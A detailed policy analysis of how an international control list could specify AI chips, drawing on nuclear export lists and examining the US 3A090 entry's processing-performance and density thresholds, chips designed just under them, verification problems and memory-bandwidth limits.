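# Specifying AI chips and compute thresholds for a binding international control list

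## What a control list entry does, and what one for AI chips would need

A control list is a legal list of goods, software and technology that exporters may not send abroad without a licence, or may not send at all. Governments keep such lists for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also listed advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. No list that binds every state covers these chips. Whether anyone could write such a list depends largely on the details of which property of the chip to measure, where to set the limit, who does the measuring, and who updates the limit as chips improve.

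### The parts of an entry

Nuclear trade supplies the best-developed models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) consists of 48 governments that decide by consensus which nuclear exports to control, and one of its two lists covers dual-use goods. Entry 2.C.11 in the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) concerns maraging steel, a very strong alloy suited to the fast-spinning rotors of the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. It covers steel "capable of" a tensile strength (the parameter) of 1950 megapascals or more (the threshold) at 20 °C. A technical note defines "capable of" to include steel both before and after heat treatment. Without that note, an exporter could avoid the control by shipping the steel untreated and leaving the buyer to harden it. An exclusion note exempts any piece whose dimensions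 are all 75 millimetres or less.

Many entries combine several parameters. Frequency changers, which set the speed of electric motors and can drive centrifuges, are controlled only if they meet all three of these conditions: an output of 40 volt-amperes or more, a frequency of 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2%. A frequency changer with 0.3% control is outside this entry, however high its frequency. Joining parameters with "all of the following" narrows an entry, while "either of the following" widens it. Each condition added with "and" gives manufacturers another way to design a product that isn't covered.

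Some rules apply to the whole list. Second-hand goods are controlled in the same way as new ones. An unlisted machine is still controlled if a listed component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it, so a server full of listed chips might be controlled even if the server itself is not listed. For component parts in general, the governments have only promised to keep looking for "a workable definition".

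Items below a control list's threshold can still be controlled through a catch-all clause, which applies because of the buyer's purpose, whatever the properties of the goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to require authorisation for unlisted items that are or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. Czech law, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), covers unlisted dual-use items when the exporter has grounds for suspecting a use of concern. Such a clause can cover a product modified to fall below a threshold, but only when somebody knows or suspects the buyer's purpose.

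Small wording errors can make an entry too broad or leave a loophole. In a letter the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the Group's chair explained several amendments to the dual-use list. Lawyers could have read the old entry on tritium plants as covering every purification system that uses metal hydrides, though the drafters meant only those for hydrogen isotopes. The entry on mass spectrometers used an outdated unit of mass, which the Group replaced to close a possible legal loophole. Chip makers' lawyers would read an AI entry just as closely, with much more money at stake.

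### From voluntary lists to a binding one

The nuclear dual-use list has force only because governments copy it into their own law. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) uses code letters to mark entries that came from international lists, with N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list and W for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar body for conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Zangger Committee, an older group of nuclear suppliers, acknowledges that its agreements have "no status in international law" and that each member enters into them unilaterally, according to a text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026).

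Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council may determine that a situation threatens international peace and then order measures that every member state must carry out. This takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If the Council attaches a list to such an order, as it did when it banned the supply of nuclear goods to North Korea, the list binds even states that had no part in writing it.

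No Security Council list covers AI hardware. The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable AI systems on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These requests are far less specific than a list of processors. The Center on International Cooperation's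 *Aware but Unwired*, also published in September 2026, says that the Council has barely worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace under the Charter, and that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a new AI body.

### What an AI chip computes

A neural network is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids. To process text, a chip multiplies the input by one grid after another. Each of these grid multiplications consists of many small steps, and each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. AI chips do huge numbers of these steps in parallel.

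Numbers stored in more bits can be more precise. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, which engineers want for physical simulation. A 16-bit number carries about three, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Neural networks can work well with low-precision numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, and increasingly with 8-bit ones, and they often run the finished models with 8-bit or 4-bit ones.

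A control list that limits chip speed has to account for number format, because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers and fewer than 70 trillion on 64-bit numbers. Under a limit that counted only 64-bit operations, the H100 would be rated at less than a tenth of the speed that AI developers get from it, and a limit in "operations per second" that did not specify the format would be ambiguous. The US measure, total processing performance, multiplies the operations by the bit length, which gives about 15,800 for the H100 in either of the two shorter formats.

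A chip usually runs a model more slowly than its rated arithmetic speed suggests, because the weights sit in separate memory chips and the arithmetic units idle while they wait for them. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read essentially all of it to produce each token (a word or part of one). The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, no matter how fast the arithmetic is. Operators recover much of the unused arithmetic capacity by serving many users with each pass through the weights.

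Links between chips matter most in training, when developers adjust a model's weights using vast amounts of data. Thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange their updates. Running a finished model, called inference, requires far less communication with the outside, since the chips receive a question and send back text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases a proposal on this difference. It describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text of answers but not the updates for a large training run.

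### Five tests for a parameter

A drafter could write an entry around any of these properties. Five tests help to tell a usable parameter from a poor one.

The threshold in a control list entry should measure a property that the feared use depends on. Tensile strength does this for centrifuge steel, because a rotor has to survive its own spin. Chips are harder because nobody has agreed on the feared use. It might be training a dangerous model, running a great many copies of one, or a military application, and these depend on different properties of the hardware. Onni Aarne and James Petrie, who have studied chips with built-in compliance mechanisms, decline to propose numbers for this reason. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they say the right definition depends on the policy goal, the state of the technology and the assessment of risk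 at the time. A Council resolution would have to settle the goal before its annex could define the controlled chips.

Someone other than the seller should be able to measure the property that a control list entry specifies. For machine tools, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's procedure is to measure each axis on five machines of a model by a named international standard and average the results. National authorities may accept the builder's figure if the builder followed the procedure, and a builder whose machine falls just outside the limits should reaffirm the tool's accuracy every eighteen months. By contrast, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures for training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Chips should be easier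 to check, since an inspector can buy one and test it.

An entry should be hard to design around, meaning that a maker cannot bring a product just under the threshold and keep most of its usefulness. Frequency changers illustrate the problem. *How does EU Regulation 428/2009 apply to AC drives?* (Collins, 2016) mentions a range of motor drives that stops at 550 hertz, 50 below the limit. If only software holds a drive to that frequency, a small download can remove the restriction, so the nuclear list also controls software and encryption keys specially designed to raise an uncontrolled drive above the threshold. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie find the American record somewhat reassuring. They write that after the US tightened its definition in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, but it is also decent evidence that the definition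 is hard to design around, since buyers have little reason to break the law when they can legally buy a good substitute.

A control list entry should spare ordinary goods. The nuclear entry for beryllium, a metal useful in weapons, excludes emeralds and aquamarines, which are beryllium minerals. For an AI chip entry, the ordinary goods include gaming graphics cards, which are also good at AI. Aarne and Petrie judged in 2025 that Nvidia's leading gaming cards were not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips, and arguably better value. They would probably still exempt gaming cards, while trying to limit their use in large clusters and to stop any single buyer from stockpiling them.

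The number should also hold for years. Physics determines how strong a centrifuge rotor must be, so that requirement does not rise over time, whereas chips get faster with every generation. The training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, a limit set at the level of today's leading models would be a sixteenth of what leading models use two years from now. Even nuclear lists need updating. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's technical experts discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). Aarne and Petrie expect that states would have to renegotiate the thresholds for AI chips continuously.

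### How a threshold errs

These tests conflict, as an invented example with three chips shows. The first is a data-centre chip with a speed of 100 in some unit and fast links to neighbouring chips. The second is a gaming card with a speed of 60 and slow links. The third is a data-centre chip that its maker has slowed to 55 for export while keeping its fast links.

| Rule | Data-centre chip | Gaming card | Slowed data-centre chip |
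|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of 80 or more | Listed | Free | Free |
| Speed of 50 or more | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Speed of 50 or more, and fast links | Listed | Free | Listed |

A speed limit of 80 misses the slowed chips, which a buyer can assemble into a large training cluster. A limit of 50 covers them, but it also requires a licence from every shop that exports gaming cards. No single speed limit can separate the two products, because the gaming cards that the drafter wants to spare are faster than the chips that the drafter wants to catch, so the entry needs a second parameter. The maker can then respond with a chip that has a speed of 49, or one whose links fall just short of "fast", and the drafter has to revise the entry again.

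### Why list chips at all

Algorithms, data and finished models are hard to control because they are files, which are easily copied. Computing hardware is different in three ways, which Ansari draws from the policy literature. Large training runs need physical plant and a great deal of power, so others can detect them; a supplier can refuse to sell an advanced chip; and the computation can be counted. Advanced chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and Aarne and Petrie observe that a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the great majority of them, in a limited number of large data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch and advances in distributed training let many scattered sites work together.

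One objection is that chips are too general-purpose to list. The same hardware can train a chatbot, simulate the climate or model molecules, and Ansari notes that an inspector cannot tell from power consumption alone which of these the hardware is doing. Current export controls provide no way to verify what a buyer does with the chips after the sale, or to stop a barred customer from renting the same capacity over the internet. Some states would also resist any outside say over their computing on grounds of sovereignty.

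Having many ordinary uses does not seem a sufficient reason to keep a good off a control list. Frequency changers are on the nuclear list even though they are commonly sold as variable speed drives and laboratory power supplies. Listing them is tolerable because it leads to a licence decision. The exporting government obtains a statement of end use and an assurance against nuclear explosive use, and can then allow the sale. An outright Council ban would leave far less room for legitimate sales, and a badly drafted entry could deprive people of gaming cards or weather computers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a list of banned goods than against a list of goods that need a licence.

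The harder problem is that researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a threshold that keeps some capability out of reach today will not do so for long. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same discoveries help those who own more chips, who stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences, so a regime need only govern the most advanced models at any given time. This is persuasive if the worry is who has the strongest models, but less so if the worry is a fixed capability, such as competent help with making a pathogen, which is just as dangerous when it takes less computation. For such capabilities, a chip list delays access, and the length of the delay depends on how long a few firms remain the only source of advanced chips. Ansari thinks this period is already shrinking, and that reliable meters inside the chips, which could show what buyers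 do with them, need up to four years of development and a further four to spread widely enough.

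## Total processing performance and performance density

The United States has the most developed control-list entry for AI chips, so the drafter of an international one would probably start there. The entry is 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The Bureau has rewritten 3A090 several times since October 2022. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns data centres that rent computing power to customers abroad. That rule also identifies the chips through 3A090 and measures the rented capacity in total processing performance (TPP), according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

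For processors, the entry depends on total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed, and performance density, which measures its speed per square millimetre of silicon.

### How to work out a chip's TPP

The technical notes to the entry, as they stand in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), define TPP as follows:

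TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step's multiplication and addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

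Anyone who knows a chip's design can calculate its TPP. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the matrix units, called tensor cores, that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Each core could multiply two 4-by-4 grids of 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. This takes 64 multiply-accumulate steps, because each of the 16 results is a sum of four products. Nvidia's V100 had 640 of these cores and ran at 1.53 billion cycles a second, so it could do about 62.7 trillion steps a second. Its TPP is 2 × 62.7 × 16, or about 2,005.

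The H100's 16-bit speed gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, and its 8-bit speed gives almost the same.

Formats do not always give such similar results, and when they differ the exporter must use the highest. This matters for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The speeds below come from *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, an article on the hardware news site Tom's Hardware.

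| Arithmetic on the H20 | Trillion operations per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 296 | 2,368 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 148 | 2,368 |
| 32-bit, tensor cores | 74 | 2,368 |
| 32-bit, general-purpose cores | 44 | 1,408 |
| 64-bit | 1 | 64 |

The H20's TPP is 2,368. If the agency had based the measure on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 would score 1,408, which is below every limit in the entry. The notes don't define "processing unit", so a regulator could count the tensor cores and the general-purpose cores as separate units and add their scores. The H20 would then score 3,776 and need a licence. The published rating counts only the tensor cores.

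Exporters must also ignore the gain from sparsity. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, the chip does the same job in about half the time, and sellers often advertise the doubled speed. Tom's Hardware mistook the H100's 989 trillion operations per second for a sparse figure, halved it, and got a TPP of 7,912, which is half the true value. The H100 is over the limit either way, but the same mistake would make a chip with a TPP of 6,000 appear to be under the main limit of 4,800.

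The original entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also had a limit of 4,800 but defined the quantity more loosely, as bit length multiplied by TOPS (trillions of operations per second). Exporters complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and that the notes, which included "bitwise operations", could cover almost any data processing. The notes also took the bit length from the longest input or output. A tensor core can multiply 16-bit numbers and output a 32-bit result, so a literal reader could count the operation as 32-bit and double the chip's rating. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency considered publishing a guide to the old calculation but simplified the text instead.

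The rewrite may have opened a small loophole. The 2022 entry covered analogue units, which compute with continuous electrical signals, by multiplying their operations by eight. The current entry covers chips with "digital processing units", so a chip that does its matrix arithmetic in analogue circuits arguably falls outside it.

### Why density matters

A limit on total processing performance (TPP) applies to each chip separately, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. If a maker divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, and the four together would match one H100. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on performance density in October 2023.

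Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", which is the total area of the chip's logic dies (pieces of silicon that compute rather than store memory) made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100's die is about 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Cutting the chip into *n* equal pieces divides both the TPP and the area by *n*, so each piece still has a density of about 19.4. A density threshold therefore catches small chips that a limit on TPP alone misses.

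Density also let the agency lower the TPP limit without covering unintended products. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials wanted a limit of 1,600 for data-centre chips. On its own, that limit would have covered gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips that nobody was worried about. The V100, for example, is an old chip with a TPP of 2,005. It needs a die of about 815 square millimetres to reach that TPP, so its density is only about 2.5, which is too low for it to be controlled.

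For data-centre chips, the entry now has four limits:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a full licence to send China a data-centre chip covered by paragraph a, and officials would normally refuse the licence. For a chip covered by paragraph b, exporters could notify the agency and ship if officials raised no objection within 25 days. Paragraph b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 fits both a.1 and b.2. The stricter paragraph presumably applies, but a binding list should make that explicit.

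Under the thresholds in the table, a chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not controlled. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is not controlled if its performance density is below 3.2, and one between 2,400 and 4,800 is not controlled if its density is below 1.6. A designer can therefore still sell a fairly fast chip outside the controls, but only by using a lot of silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres, and one just under 4,800 needs 3,000, nearly four times the area of an H100.

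### Three chips that stay just under the limits

Within weeks of the October 2023 announcement, the press was reporting that Nvidia had three new data-centre chips for China. Tom's Hardware listed their specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit that it stays under | Margin | Chips needed to match one H100's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 (b.1) | 1.3% | 6.7 |
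| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 (b.2) | 2.2% | 8.3 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 (b.2) | 3.5% | 10.2 |

Each chip falls just below a different threshold. The H20's density is above 1.6, so it would need a licence or a notification if its TPP rose by 32. The L20 has enough TPP for b.2 and avoids control only because its density is 0.07 too low. The L2 has a much higher density than the other two, but its TPP is below 1,600, where density does not count.

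Nvidia slowed the three chips by very different amounts. The H20 uses the same silicon design as the H100 with most of the arithmetic disabled, which leaves 15% of the H100's TPP. The L2 uses the same design as Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card with a TPP of 1,936 and a density of about 6.6. The L4 needed a full licence for China under a.2, but the L2, which is a fifth slower, needed none. The limits therefore slowed the fastest chips much more than small ones, although a buyer needs ten L2s to replace one H100.

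Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that these chips were good enough for the use that worried the United States. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an openly available language model that matched or beat leading open models on several tests. Tencent said in the documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. In the training code, Gupta and colleagues found software that runs only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia chips have supported only since 2020, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. They acknowledge that this evidence fits the H100 as well as it fits the H20, so the claim that Tencent used H20s depends on the company's own statement. That statement is more believable because Tencent had openly named controlled chips in papers on other models.

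Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software lets developers sidestep a limit on TPP. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they cite a strong model that Tencent trained on legal chips but do not report how many chips it used, how long the training took, or what the same run would have cost on H100s. Aarne and Petrie, by contrast, call the 2023 definition a useful proof of concept because smuggling replaced legal circumvention. Nvidia complicated this by designing the H20 as a legal workaround after the new definition came out. Both accounts can be true, since a company that could buy H20s legally could train good models, while a company that wanted the best hardware still had a reason to smuggle H100s.

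Del Sozzo and colleagues put the remaining speed gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, shrinking to 3.54 times under a later change in US policy. The larger gap is a serious obstacle for legal buyers, even if some of them manage to train good models.

### Gaming cards and the data-centre test

Companies often sell the same silicon to gamers and to data centres. Nvidia uses its AD104 design in both the L4, a data-centre card, and the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. In 2023 the L4 needed a licence for China and the 4070 Ti did not, because a note to 3A090 exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. A gaming card at or above 4,800 falls under the entry, but the exporter can use the notification route instead of applying for a licence. The GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, was above the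 limit because it does 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 5,280. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D.

A maker cannot avoid the test by calling a product a gaming card. According to CSET, officials check whether the chip has features that only data centres need, such as a socket for a very fast connection, and whether the maker promotes it for data centres in press releases or datasheets. Thea Kendler, then the responsible assistant secretary, said that even without such marketing "the item may still be designed for data center use". Tom's Hardware cites a 4070 Ti with a fanless heatsink or a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the card. Both suit cards that sit side by side in a server, so officials would treat the product as a data-centre board.

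Some differences between the two kinds of product are only in software. Nvidia's drivers stopped 4090s from exchanging data directly with each other, which made them less useful in clusters. In June 2024, as Gupta and colleagues describe, a start-up called Tiny Corp published modified drivers that removed the restriction. The frequency changers on the nuclear list raise the same problem, and governments responded by controlling the software that unlocks them.

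The word "marketed" would be hard to apply consistently on an international list. American officials can review the marketing of a few American companies and question them about it. Under a Security Council list, every government would judge its own chip makers' advertising, and a government that wanted to help its industry could accept a gaming label without question. Officials in other countries could check physical features, such as sockets, cooling and links between cards, but listing those features would also show designers which ones to leave out to avoid the controls.

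### Ordinary processors over the limit

The agency probably did not mean 3A090 to control central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every computer. Its note to 3A090 lists the kinds of chip it had in mind, from graphics processors to programmable logic devices. The list leaves out CPUs, though the agency named them in a separate, broader entry that it wrote at the same time. But 3A090 applies to any chip that meets its limits. CSET analysed more than 900 products, including CPUs, and found that Tesla's D1 and three of the start-up Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs might need a full licence for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need a notification.

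This happened because CPU designers have been adding small matrix units to their chips. Transferring data between a CPU and a separate AI chip takes time, and writing software for two processors is harder than for one, so some companies run AI models on the CPU alone. At the time of CSET's analysis, the Chinese cloud company Alibaba was advertising Intel's Xeons for this purpose as an alternative to AI chips.

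CPU makers rarely publish speeds in trillions of operations per second, so CSET multiplied operations per core per clock cycle, the number of cores, and cycles per second. The choice of clock speed can decide whether a chip is controlled. A hypothetical CPU might have 60 cores, each of which can do 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. At its "boost" speed of 3 billion cycles per second, it does 360 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,880 and a density of 1.92 and puts it in b.1. At its normal speed of 2 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 1,920 and its density is 1.28, so it is not controlled. The American notes ask for the theoretical maximum, which suggests the boost speed, but CSET found that the agency had given no specific guidance on this for CPUs.

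An international entry could cover or exempt CPUs, and CSET describes drawbacks to each. If CPUs are covered, American companies either lose sales in China or disable the matrix units, as Intel did with a related feature on an earlier CPU, and Chinese buyers have more reason to turn to domestic suppliers. If CPUs are exempt, China gets more hardware for running AI models and can move some of its scarce AI chips from running models to training them. An exemption looks reasonable if the main concern is training, since CSET knew of CPUs being used mainly to run finished models. But the exemption would need a definition of a CPU, and a chip maker could then add a few general-purpose cores to an AI chip to qualify.

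### Packages, wafers and old factories

Many recent AI chips consist of several dies in one package. Nvidia adopted this design with its Blackwell generation in 2024, partly because a die can't be larger than the area a chip factory can print at once. If officials rated each die separately, a maker could stay under a threshold by dividing a powerful chip into small dies and packaging them together. CSET explains that exporters must therefore add up the TPP and the area at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. Two dies that each have a TPP of 3,000 count as one chip with a TPP of 6,000, and so do two such chips packaged separately but bonded to the same board.

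The TPP count stops at the board. Counting whole servers would control large numbers of ordinary ones, because enough modest chips in one server exceed any limit. It would also have meant that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia sold the H20 as a module for eight-module servers, and eight modules have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than one H100. The agency has a separate entry for computers that contain listed chips. It refused one company's request to exempt civilian products containing a single listed chip, because exporters could then evade the control by building chips into larger products.

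Makers can also get around the density limit by adding silicon that does no arithmetic, because the applicable area includes parts of a logic die such as the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. For example, a package with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5.75. Adding a second logic die of 330 square millimetres, filled with cache, lowers the density to 3.15, and the package is no longer controlled. The extra cache might even improve the chip. The cost of the silicon limits this approach, but drafters could close the gap by counting only the area of the dies that do the arithmetic.

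The entry counts only die area made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the chip's surface and are made at about 16 nanometres and below. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap die from an older factory, where transistors lie flat. But a chip made entirely in an older factory has an applicable area of zero, so calculating its density means dividing by zero. The sensible reading is that such a chip is uncontrolled until its TPP reaches 4,800, which would take a great deal of old silicon. A binding entry could settle this in one sentence.

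Whether a wafer-sized chip is controlled, by contrast, depends in practice only on its TPP. A factory normally cuts each round silicon wafer into dozens of dies, but the American company Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece, making a single chip of roughly 46,000 square millimetres. A chip of that size reaches a TPP of 4,800 at a density of only about 0.1, so density has no effect. The 2022 entry applied only to chips with very fast links to other chips, a condition that Nvidia designed its A800 and H800 not to meet. A wafer-sized chip has less need of such links because its cores exchange data on the same piece of silicon. The 2023 version dropped the condition, and Gupta and colleagues note that it brought in the Cerebras chip.

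### Peak speed and achieved speed

The main objection to TPP is that no chip runs at its theoretical peak for long. In its study of CPUs, CSET says the calculation of peak performance assumes that the chip is properly cooled, all the data is already in registers, memory never delays the work, and no operation depends on the result of another. Real programs routinely break these assumptions, some far more than others.

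This shortfall from peak speed varies by chip and by job, so limits based on peak speed can rank chips incorrectly. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory faster, so it can answer a single user more quickly. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, so they must be measuring something other than peak arithmetic. Peak speed is also becoming a poorer guide because memory is improving more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory have taken more than three years to double.

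The same problem affects any rule that counts chips in units of TPP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that nobody should hold more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If inspectors convert by TPP, that limit is 253,184 TPP, and an owner could keep 106 H20s without reporting them. That might be a fair equivalence for large training runs, which need a lot of arithmetic, but 106 H20s are far more useful than 16 H100s for running finished models.

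The agency multiplies by bit length, so it treats one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations. This prevents a maker from raising or lowering a chip's rating just by choosing which format to advertise. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a popular claim about the pace of Nvidia's progress for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. But multiplying by bit length introduces another distortion, because an 8-bit operation often does as much useful work as a 16-bit one. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which converting a language model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changed a standard measure of its accuracy by about 0.02%. That conversion gets about twice the work from the same chip without changing its TPP.

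It would be a mistake to limit only achieved speed, which inspectors could measure by timing a standard AI model on each chip. The result depends on software, which improves after the sale, so a chip that was legal on the day of export could exceed the limit a year later with no change to the hardware. A maker could also ship a chip with slow software and release the fast version afterwards. Software can't raise a chip's theoretical peak, except by using sparsity or unlocking disabled parts. Peak speed is an upper limit on achieved speed, which makes it a stable legal quantity but a crude measure of what a chip is worth to its owner. That crudeness is a good reason to keep TPP and measure something else alongside it.

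### Who could check the numbers

An inspector could check both measures on a finished chip. To check the area, the inspector can open the package, measure the dies, and use a microscope to see whether the transistors are planar. To check the TPP, a laboratory can run simple matrix multiplications in each format and compare the results with the claimed speed. A faster result disproves the claim, but a slower one proves little because the maker may have limited the chip's performance.

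The American notes tell exporters to assume that a chip's peak speed is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That works reasonably well when a company wants to impress its customers, but once a licence depends on the number, a company selling just under a limit has a strong reason to understate it. The notes also don't specify whether a part that software has switched off counts towards the theoretical maximum. CSET describes how Intel first switched off a feature of one CPU with a software update to the chip and only later disabled it physically. An international entry should count a switched-off part unless the maker has disabled it permanently in the hardware.

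TPP and performance density are much harder to check before the chip is a finished product. Most AI chip companies design chips and pay a factory, called a foundry, to make them. CSET reports that foundries have no technology for screening a customer's design files for TPP or density, so they rely on what the customer tells them. The numbers can also change after the chip leaves the foundry, because a company may disable parts of a die during testing and packaging, or put several dies together.

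Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule, a foundry that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can overcome this presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that most AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. To estimate the count, the company multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre.

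Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Transistor count is a worse measure of AI ability than TPP because transistors can be used for any purpose, but the foundry can calculate it without trusting the customer.

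## Memory bandwidth and interconnect limits

Memory bandwidth is the most promising measure to use alongside TPP, because it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia's H20 is the standard example. The US limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia could slow the H20's arithmetic and still give it 4,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3,350.

### Why memory holds back a finished model

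A chip's top speed in generating tokens for a single user is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, the H100's limit is 48 tokens a second. The H20, with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, has a higher limit of about 57, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its total processing performance (TPP).

The H100's faster arithmetic doesn't help because arithmetic takes so little of the time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. The H20 does these in about half a millisecond, but it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights. Its arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time, and the H100's are idle more than 99% of the time.

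This bound leaves out several things, most importantly batching, in which the operator serves many users with each reading of the weights. At about 37 users, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading, and adding more users doesn't increase its total output. The H100 doesn't reach that point until about 295 users, where it produces far more text in total than the H20.

Batching doesn't spread every memory read across users, though. The chip also keeps a separate cache for each user, which holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far, and it has to read that cache again for every new token. The cache for a conversation of several thousand words can realistically take up 2.5 gigabytes. If every user's cache is that size, the chip can't produce more tokens per second than its bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by 2.5, however many users it serves.

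| Limit for the 70-gigabyte model | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Tokens a second, one user | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| Tokens a second in total, limited by arithmetic | 2,100 | 14,100 | 14,100 |
| Tokens a second in total, limited by 2.5 GB caches | 1,600 | 1,340 | 1,920 |

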